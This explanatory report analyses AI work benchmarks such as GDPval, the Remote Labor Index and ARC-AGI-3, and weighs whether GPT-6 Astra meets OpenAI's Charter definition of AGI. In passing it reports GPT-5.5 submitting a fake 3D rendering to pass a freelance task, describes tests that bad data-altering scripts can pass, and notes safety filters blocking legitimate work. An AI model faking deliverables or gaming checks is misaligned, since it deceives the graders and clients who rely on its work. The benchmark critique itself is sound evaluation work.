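The figures for OpenAI's own models from 2025 probably include ties. The paper calls them win rates and defines them as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the expert's, which would exclude ties. But GPT-5's 39.0% is almost the same as the 38.8% that The Decoder later compared with GPT-5.2's score.

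A bigger uncertainty is who did the grading. Human experts graded the first round. OpenAI's April announcement doesn't specify the grader, and Chatterji told the forum in June that it can be a person or a machine. If OpenAI switched to an automated grader, part of the rise from 39% to 85% may come from the switch. The switch probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because the automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. But it could easily account for a few points, which is all that separates most of the models tested in April.

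### GDPval-AA, a ranking of models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its tables no longer included the win-or-tie rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has a row for GDPval-AA v2 instead. This comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs models on GDPval tasks itself, compares their work with one another's and gives each model an Elo rating. Chess players use the same system. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the usual formula for A's expected share of the points against B, with a tie counting as half, is

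1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, scored 1,747.8, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,493.7. If Artificial Analysis uses the usual Elo scale, that 254-point gap means Sol should win about 81% of direct comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6, which is 12 points more than Sol, so on the same scale it should win only about 52% of comparisons with Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the scores of Fable 5 and Sol as similar.

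A GDPval-AA Elo rating can't show whether a model's work is better than a person's. A model could have the highest rating whether its work was worse than every expert's or better. The rating also can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against human experts, so it can't replace the rate that OpenAI stopped publishing.

Patwardhan and colleagues say an advantage of GDPval is that its scores have no upper limit, because evaluators could replace the human expert's work with work from increasingly strong models and keep measuring. That would help rank models, but it would remove the comparison with humans that the Charter definition requires.

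### What happened to Astra's score

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, and the launch tables also left out GDPval-AA. OpenAI had already stopped reporting the win-or-tie rate two months earlier, which makes a bad result for Astra a less likely reason for the missing GDPval score.

Partial information has appeared since then. OpenAI released a newer version of the model on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions GDPval v2, an internal successor to the test with long workflows from real projects in sectors such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

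OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra on the successor to GDPval, but the reported gain of 6.2 points doesn't show the model's score. The gain could be from 30% to 36.2% or from 85% to 91.2%, which would have very different implications for a claim about AGI.

In December, OpenAI's economists used the original test in *The demand for frontier intelligence*. They sorted the test's tasks by business department, measured where GPT-5.6 had improved most over GPT-5.5, and compared those gains with growth in the use of the company's most capable models. They must have had GDPval results for GPT-5.6, but the study doesn't give the scores.

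Artificial Analysis (2026) also ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and reported on 9 September that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. These counts don't measure the quality of the work. Astra's launch tables include the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite score that included GDPval-AA as one of ten tests in April. If it still did in September, GDPval made a small, indirect contribution to those tables.

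None of these later publications gives a reason for leaving out the win-or-tie rate either, so the explanations below are still conjecture:

- *The test no longer separated OpenAI's best models.* GPT-5.5 gained only 1.9 points on GPT-5.4, and the more expensive Pro version of each scored slightly lower than the standard one.
- *OpenAI was already working on GDPval v2.* It may have seen little point in publishing more results from a test that it was about to replace.
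- *Expert grading took too long.* At over an hour for each comparison, grading one model as in the original paper takes about 2,000 hours of professionals' time.
- *The results were unflattering.* OpenAI's models may have improved too little, or a competitor's model may have done better.

The most likely reasons seem to be a lack of separation and a planned replacement, which are related. Unflattering results may be another reason, although OpenAI published the July table that ranked Claude Fable 5 above OpenAI's flagship model.

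### Wins, ties and equal experts

Suppose graders compare a model's work with experts' work on 100 tasks and record 40 wins for the model, 30 ties and 30 losses. The win-or-tie rate is 70%. But the Charter requires a system to "outperform" people, and this model outperformed the experts on only 40 tasks.

In a second invented case, a human expert takes the model's place and is exactly as good as the expert who did the original work. If 30% of the comparisons are still ties, each expert wins half of the remaining 70%, so the new expert's win-or-tie rate is 65% (35% wins plus 30% ties). Equal performance therefore gives a score above 50% whenever there are ties, although people may take 50% as the mark of equality. In this example, a model that scores 70% is only a little better than the experts, since it wins 40% of the comparisons and loses 30%.

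OpenAI's April table combines wins and ties, so GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% does not show how often it outperformed the experts. It did so in most comparisons only if fewer than about 35% were ties. It won more often than it lost unless ties made up about 70% or more of the comparisons, which seems unlikely. The score is therefore good evidence that graders tended to prefer GPT-5.5's work, but weaker evidence that it did better than the experts in most comparisons.

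### From single tasks to whole jobs

A job usually consists of many tasks, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If a job needs ten tasks in a row and a system has an independent 85% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of succeeding at all ten is about 20% (0.85^10).

The 20% figure assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. The system could complete anywhere from none of the jobs, if every job contained at least one failure, to 85% of them, if it failed every task in the other 15%. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, because a system that misreads one kind of spreadsheet is likely to misread it every time, and clustering raises the chance of a job without failures above 20%. Small flaws that nobody counts as failures can also build up from one task to the next, which lowers the chance of completing a job. A person who checked the work after each task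 could catch many errors, but the system would then be less autonomous.

It would also be wrong to use GPT-5.5's 84.9% as a success rate in this calculation. Work that loses a comparison is worse than somebody else's, but it may still be perfectly usable. The equal expert in the earlier example had a win-or-tie rate of 65%, and 0.65 multiplied by itself ten times is about 1%. Treating that rate as a success rate would therefore imply, falsely, that experienced professionals complete only one job in a hundred.

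The researchers asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for harmful mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

Those few catastrophic failures could matter more than all the others. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so 3% of its losses is almost 2% of all its work. If the same 3% applied to a model that lost only 15% of the time, about one deliverable in 220 would be catastrophic. The average task in the open subset is worth about $400, so 220 tasks are worth about $88,000, and a single lawsuit or medical injury can cost more. The win-or-tie rate would count that failure as one loss. Experts make disastrous mistakes too,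 but the paper doesn't report how often, so GDPval can't show whether the models are more dangerous than the people they might replace.

### Would a high score meet the Charter definition?

On GDPval, graders considered GPT-5.5's office work at least as good as an experienced professional's about 85% of the time when the model had a clear request and the files it needed. That is a large advance on the models of 2025, but the Charter definition of AGI requires more.

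The system has to be "highly autonomous", but in GDPval a person still does some of the hardest thinking, deciding what needs doing. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. In one experiment, researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these shorter requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

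Somebody also has to check the result. On average, an expert needs 404 minutes for a task in the open subset, while GPT-5 needs about four and a half, which makes it 90 times as fast. But suppose that an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing GPT-5's work and redoes the whole task whenever it is not good enough. If GPT-5's work is good enough 39% of the time, the average task takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

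which is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work without AI. With GPT-5.5's score in place of GPT-5's and the same review time, the expert would be at most 2.4 times as fast, even if the model worked instantly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this calculation is hard on the models, because professionals get better at using them and because human work often needs reviewing too. Still, it describes a helpful tool that needs supervision rather than a highly autonomous worker.

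GDPval also covers much less than "most economically valuable work". It leaves out physical work and tasks that require much unwritten know-how, access to personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. The researchers list these limits and call the test an initial cut of knowledge work. The open subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that they count, or 14%. In June, Chatterji put the newest models' win-or-tie rate at about 80%, but ECO reports that he said the figure was for selected white-collar tasks, not complete occupations.

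Longer tasks may be harder for the models. In the 2025 results, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

GDPval is stricter than the Charter requires in one respect, because it compares models with experts who are probably better than most people in their occupations. These experts had an average of 14 years' experience and had passed a demanding selection. A model that only ties with them may well outperform a typical worker, so the published scores may understate how models compare with ordinary workers on these tasks. The stricter comparison still doesn't make up for work that the test leaves out.

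Patwardhan and colleagues reply to the complaints about coverage and context mainly by promising to add more occupations and tasks and to make later versions more interactive and realistic. They also defend the first version, noting that professionals drew the tasks from real work and gave them an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for how representative they were. The longer projects in GDPval v2 partly deliver the promised improvements. But OpenAI describes GDPval v2 as an internal benchmark, and until it publishes the tasks and scores, outsiders can't check whether the new version comes closer to testing whole jobs.

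## Why do tests of paid work disagree?

By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as human experts in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported in July 2026 that the same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI systems' work with that of professionals. Someone who knew only one of these figures might think the Charter definition nearly met or a long way off, depending on which figure it was.

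GPT-6 Astra's scores on four other tests of work vary widely too:

| Test | Work in the test | What earns credit | GPT-6 Astra | Best score by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks in 55 subfields | Automatic checks that score each task from 0 to 1 | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Not stated with the scores | 41.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
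| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Work that a reasonable client would accept | 20.8% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| GDPx | 206 specialist tasks in 11 fields | Probably all or nothing | 9.6% | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Much of the spread in Astra's results comes from how each test's makers chose the tasks and what they counted as success, though Astra may also be better at some of this work than at the rest.

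### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI). In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and buying samples of their past work. Most of the RLI's 240 projects come from these samples, and they range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the median task in GDPval's open subset.

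An AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) receives the freelancer's written brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The researchers gave up on detailed checklists because work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

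Evaluators can easily agree when almost all the work fails, so their agreement rate of more than 94% doesn't necessarily show more reliable judgement than the 71% for GDPval's experts. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would still agree about 95% of the time.

That 2.5% was the best automation rate in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Better models were only part of the reason, because the setup had also changed. A second agent now played a demanding client, opened the finished files and sent faulty work back, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining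 22.

Anthropic published much higher figures on 9 November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and about 20.8% for Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by roughly one project. The leading score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but one more doubling would bring it near the maximum.

How much we can trust the November figures depends partly on who graded the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human evaluators judged every project in July. The Center also tried AI judges, and 新智元 reports that they overstated GPT-5.5's rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The same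 doubt about grading applies to GDPval's 2026 scores.

### A pass rate or a partial score?

Agents' Last Exam uses a script instead of human judges to score AI agents. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 250 industry experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances, although 323 had yet to pass quality control. One example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah into a video of another race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours. The agent works on a virtual computer with ordinary desktop programs. The script then checks the files the agent leaves behind and gives the task a score between 0 and 1.

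Evaluators can average such scores or report a pass rate, the share of tasks that get full marks. A task that scores 0.6 adds to the average but not to the pass rate. Sun and colleagues stress the pass rate. On the exam's hardest tier, the average pass rate across common combinations of model and harness was below 1%. The strongest combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored under 10% on that tier and under 50% on the easiest one.

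OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, without giving the tier or the scoring rule. The next row of the same table, for OSWorld 2.0, is labelled "partial score", but the Agents' Last Exam row has no label. If 59.3% is an average of partial scores, Astra could have fully completed anywhere from none of the tasks to 59.3% of them.

The 59.3% and the paper's "under 10%" therefore do not show that Astra is six times as good as GPT-5.5. Comparisons within OpenAI's table are safer, because OpenAI presumably scored every model the same way. In that table, Astra has a modest lead of 3.8 points over Claude Opus 5 and 5.7 points over GPT-5.6 Sol.

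### Business workflows and frontier fields

Astra's lead over Sol is much larger on AutomationBench, where OpenAI lists 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol. Other developers' models soon overtook Astra. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. Scores rose quickly, but neither source explains what a model must do to complete a workflow or how well people do on the same tasks. Astra's score could mean that it fully automates about four in ten workflows, or that it gets an average of about four in ten steps right in each workflow.

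SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Its tasks come from fields including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and research on improving AI itself. In early November, Opus 5.5 led the GDPx leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and Astra with 9.6%. If every task counts equally, Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is about five tasks.

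*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that nearly every model scored exactly 0 in finance and law. This suggests all-or-nothing grading or a high threshold, because with partial credit at least some of them would have scored above 0.

The low scores also reflect how SemiAnalysis and its partners chose the tasks. Kan and colleagues write about the expertise needed to create finance and cybersecurity tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. A test built that way will produce low scores however good the models are, because its makers replace tasks that are too easy with harder ones. So the 12% score doesn't estimate how much finance, law and engineering work AI can do. The RLI's scores are better evidence of how much work AI can do, at least for freelance work. Its makers chose projects that evaluators could judge, and the projects take people about as long as jobs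 sampled at random from Upwork.

### One tax question under different rules

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from another company that sells training data, includes a question from a client named Anna. She moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better for her taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. Under US rules, homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from their taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Astra correctly concluded that either date would meet this requirement. But Anna stops meeting it around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if she delays the sale for long. Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus model found it in all five.

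Whether Astra did well depends on how the test is scored. In a GDPval-style comparison, an expert would rank its advice against a human adviser's. If the human had also forgotten the deadline, Astra could win despite the omission.

The RLI's standard has a different problem. For expert advice, "what a client would accept" can be a low or high standard, depending on how much the imagined client knows. Anna asked about two dates and got a correct answer about both, so she would probably accept Astra's work because she doesn't know that anything is missing. An evaluator who had just read a professional's version with the deadline in it might reject it.

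Whether a test gives partial credit makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a checklist for Anna's case has ten equally important items and Astra's advice meets nine. A test that averages the items would give the advice 90%. Surge AI passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so the same advice would fail. A model that missed one item in ten on every assignment would score 90% under the first rule and 0% under the second. The best model on Surge AI's 50 assignments, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

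Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show a similar contrast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave partial credit, and the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including the newer two in its title, met Epoch's standard for its employees. The 65% may matter more to an employer who can easily fix the rest, but the employee standard is more relevant for a system that is supposed to work with little supervision.

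Tests also differ in whether the AI has to notice for itself what the job requires. If Anna had asked for the last date on which she could sell and keep the exclusion, Astra would have needed only a short calculation, but in real tax work the adviser is supposed to raise the issue. Surge AI's assignments require this kind of judgement. They come with a median of 30 files, some of them irrelevant or contradictory, as in real records. In the RLI, the freelancer who did the original job supplies both the brief and the files, which ensures that they contain enough information. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and GDPval to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks in both are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate whole professions.

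GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI, perhaps mainly because the two tests ask for different kinds of product. Many RLI projects end in a 3D model, a video or an architectural design, while GDPval relies heavily on documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle better. RLI projects also take people about twice as long as GDPval tasks, but length probably isn't the main explanation. 新智元 reports that the time people needed for an RLI project did not predict whether AI would fail at it. If the kind of product does explain the difference, the two scores are compatible, since GPT-5.5 could be good at making a consultant's spreadsheet but bad at making an animated film.

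### When a model refuses

AI companies run safety filters that block answers to dangerous requests but sometimes block legitimate work too. Anna's question is unlikely to trigger them, but Kan and colleagues report that tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) sometimes do, and that filters lowered the overall GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. They think Gemini 4 Carbon probably leads in biology because its filters are weaker.

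The filters can't explain most of Astra's low score, though. Suppose that the 11 fields count equally and that filters blocked all of Astra's answers in those three. Its whole score would then come from the other eight fields, where its average would be

9.6% × 11 / 8 = 13.2%.

Even in this extreme case, Astra would fail almost seven-eighths of the time on tasks that the filters left alone.

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the test is meant to show. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and are approved. The two could get very different scores in those fields despite having the same abilities. Mythos's score would be better evidence about whether AGI exists, but a firm that can only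 buy Fable would learn more from Fable's score.

### Which work should a test sample?

Kan and colleagues call it "a mistake" to base a general-purpose test of frontier models on shares of GDP, as OpenAI did with GDPval, or on the O\*NET database. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models bring a high return, so they think a test should concentrate on those. GDPx therefore leaves out government, insurance and real estate, which is the largest of GDPval's nine sectors.

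This is sensible for an investor or a developer, who would learn little about the next model from a test full of routine letters that every model writes well. But the Charter definition refers to work that is economically valuable now, most of which people still do, not to the work that will earn AI companies the most. Quantitative trading and chip design employ few people, so a system could lead GDPx in both and still do very little of the economy's work.

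GDPx's low scores don't disprove a claim of AGI either. If its legal tasks are as exceptional as the zeros suggest, a system could fail all of them and still outperform lawyers at most of their work. The leaderboard has no scores for people, and a typical lawyer might also get 0.

Weighting by GDP is also flawed, because much of the real estate sector's output is rent, which reflects the value of buildings more than anyone's work. GDPval reduces this problem by choosing occupations by total wages, but then gives each the same number of tasks. Unless OpenAI reweights the results, an occupation with a small wage bill counts as much as one with a large wage bill, so 84.9% of comparisons need not represent 84.9% of the wages earned from this work.

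The other two samples also measure different things. Sun and colleagues group occupations that use software in similar ways and include some tasks from every group, rather than ranking industries by economic size. This covers a broad range of work but gives no weight to how common each kind is. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work, and its exclusions include physical labour, long-term evaluation and direct contact with clients. A system that passed more than half of the RLI would be doing most freelance projects of certain kinds, which is much less than most work.

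A test's result can depend heavily on which tasks it samples. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at 80% of routine office work and 10% of specialist work, and that routine work accounts for 90% of office wages. The system then outperforms people at 73% of office work, weighted by wages. A test with equal numbers of routine and specialist tasks would put the figure at 45%, and a test with only specialist tasks would put it at 10%. Only the wage-weighted figure would count as "most" office work.

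None of these tests covers physical work, so the bar for "most" is higher still. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours. Physical tasks as a whole would then fill about 45% of hours, leaving 55% for non-physical work. A system without a body would have to outperform people at about 91% of that non-physical work, including meetings, teaching and care, to cover more than half of all hours. If the 34% refers to all physical tasks, the system would need about 76%. The requirement would probably be lower if work were measured by wages instead of hours, since Anthropic finds that the workers most exposed to robots tend to earn less.

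### Who builds the tests

SemiAnalysis made GDPx with 14 partner companies, such as Living Context for finance and Chakra for law. Kan and colleagues credit recent improvements in specialised benchmarks largely to start-ups that build "RL environments", simulated tasks used to train models by rewarding them when they succeed. A company that sells such environments for legal work has a commercial interest in showing that today's models are bad at law, because that gives developers a reason to buy. Surge AI and Scale AI also have something to sell when models fail, while OpenAI, which built GDPval, benefits when models do well.

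These interests don't make the tests wrong. A vendor known for broken or unfair tasks would soon lose customers, and Surge AI puts each task through three layers of expert review. OpenAI published first results in which a competitor's model beat its own. But vendors are still likely to prefer hard tasks, and a score for human professionals would show whether the tasks were too hard.

Outsiders can't easily check the tasks. Of the RLI's 240 projects, 230 are private, and only those count towards the score. Sun and colleagues have released 150 of their 1,490 task instances. Tasks are kept private so that developers can't train models on them, but this means that people who doubt a result have to rely on a small public sample.

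### What a sound test of a job needs

Even a fair and representative task is of little use if the grader checks the wrong thing. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, want the makers of every work benchmark to state four things:

- which work activity the task represents, such as analysis or record-keeping
- the conditions, including which materials the system receives and which it has to find
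- what the work must leave behind for the next person or system
- which parts of that product the score actually checks

Hua and colleagues found a serious mismatch between the last two in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering. In one task, a model must write a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. The tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty, correctly formatted file in the right place. The researchers wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row of the list, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed the tests, but one extra check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original list, caught them all. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a model could alter the source data and still pass.

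Hua and colleagues call such a mismatch an *evaluation gap* if the task or the benchmark's stated aim requires the missing element. Otherwise it is a *scope boundary*, which leaves the score valid but limits what anyone can conclude from it. If a test claimed only to measure tax calculations, leaving Anna's deadline out of the grading would be a scope boundary. Surge AI claims to measure professional judgement, so the same omission would be an evaluation gap in its test.

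The four requirements proposed by Hua and colleagues would make many disputes about scores easier to settle. For example, if OpenAI had stated which parts of the work its 59.3% reflects, readers could tell whether that score is comparable with the results of Sun and colleagues. But the requirements don't cover sample size or agreement between graders. They also don't call for a human score, which the Charter definition makes essential. Of the five main tests, only GDPval and the RLI include one in their published results.

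## What do the specialised benchmarks published with GPT-6 Astra show?

The forty rows of results on OpenAI's launch page range from mathematics to unfamiliar games. Astra has the best score, or the only one, in 34 of them. It ties with a competitor's model in one row and trails at least one in the other five. These results bear most directly on how general the model is:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's table | Who ran Astra |
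|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5) | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) | OpenAI |
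| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Software engineering | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity, older flaws | 100.0% | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Cybersecurity, recent flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 99.9% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, in a different harness) | ARC Prize, the owner |
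| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | A composite of several tests | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis, the owner |

OpenAI ran most of Astra's tests itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra trails Fable 5.1 by almost eight points. Some reports credit GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 65.0%, but OpenAI's table has no score for Sol on that test.

OpenAI also offers mathematical evidence from outside the benchmarks. For more than a decade, the strongest result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can check it without access to the model or to a private set of problems. A new theorem is probably better evidence of mathematical ability than a few more points on FrontierMath, although it shows nothing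 about other fields.

### What ARC-AGI-3 requires

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win.

In a made-up example of such a game, pressing one key might move a blue square left, touching red might send it back to the start, and the level might end when the square fills a gap. The player has to discover these rules by trial and error. Each real game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also checked that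 a program making a million random moves couldn't complete any level after the first.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. Thinking doesn't count as a move. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

(human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 20 moves and a system takes 40, it scores 25% on that level. If it takes 15, it scores 100%, with no bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels carry more weight.

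Sources define the "human" in this formula differently. In March, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defined it as the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player needs 20 moves, the median finisher needs 30 and an AI system needs 25, the system scores 64% against the first baseline and 100% against the second.

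Neither baseline represents the average person, since even the median leaves out everyone who failed to finish. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. A player could get that score by finishing every level with about 44% more moves than the baseline, or by failing some levels.

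### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarise earlier material when the conversation gets too long, which is called *compaction*.

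In July, OpenAI had already complained about the official setup. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from brief notes and a record of past moves, the oldest of which were dropped when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while cutting its output to about a sixth.

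The gap between the two harnesses was larger for Astra. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. Its scores rose to between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the lowest of these came with reasoning effort set to "none". The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

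People still play the games for less money than Astra. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set has at most 110, and Astra's 99.9% run cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated this comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

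NVIDIA scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels, by building an agent system around Claude Opus 5. The system stores what it learns in a lasting memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for the model without these additions, but NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of what its system adds, partly because the reasoning settings also differed.

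The choice of games matters because developers can study the public ones while they build a harness. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported scoring 99% on the public games with two older Claude models (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. They ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80 and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result. Such harnesses can transfer poorly to new games. In an earlier trial with Duke University, described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

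### Which score counts?

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Decoder explains that the test should measure the model's intelligence, and a clever harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it.

OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both do this, so OpenAI argues that if a harness deletes the reasoning, it is testing a product nobody uses. Live Science calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW points out that any developer can use the features behind it. Both can be true, since a customer can turn these features on for an OpenAI model but Anthropic can't use them for Claude.

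Chollet accepts much of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledges that this may make comparisons between companies uneven, but finds that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

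The 99.9% score seems fairer for judging a claim about AGI. Human testers could remember their plans between moves, and preserving a model's reasoning gives it a similar ability without explaining the game. The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies. The choice of score matters less when comparing the model with ordinary people, because even 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. That comparison is rough, since the estimate appears alongside results for the public games and OpenAI benefits from a low human score.

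With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

ARC Prize warned from the start that saturation would not prove AGI, and it still declines to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after the release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the system impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long recommended. But he thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many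 failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

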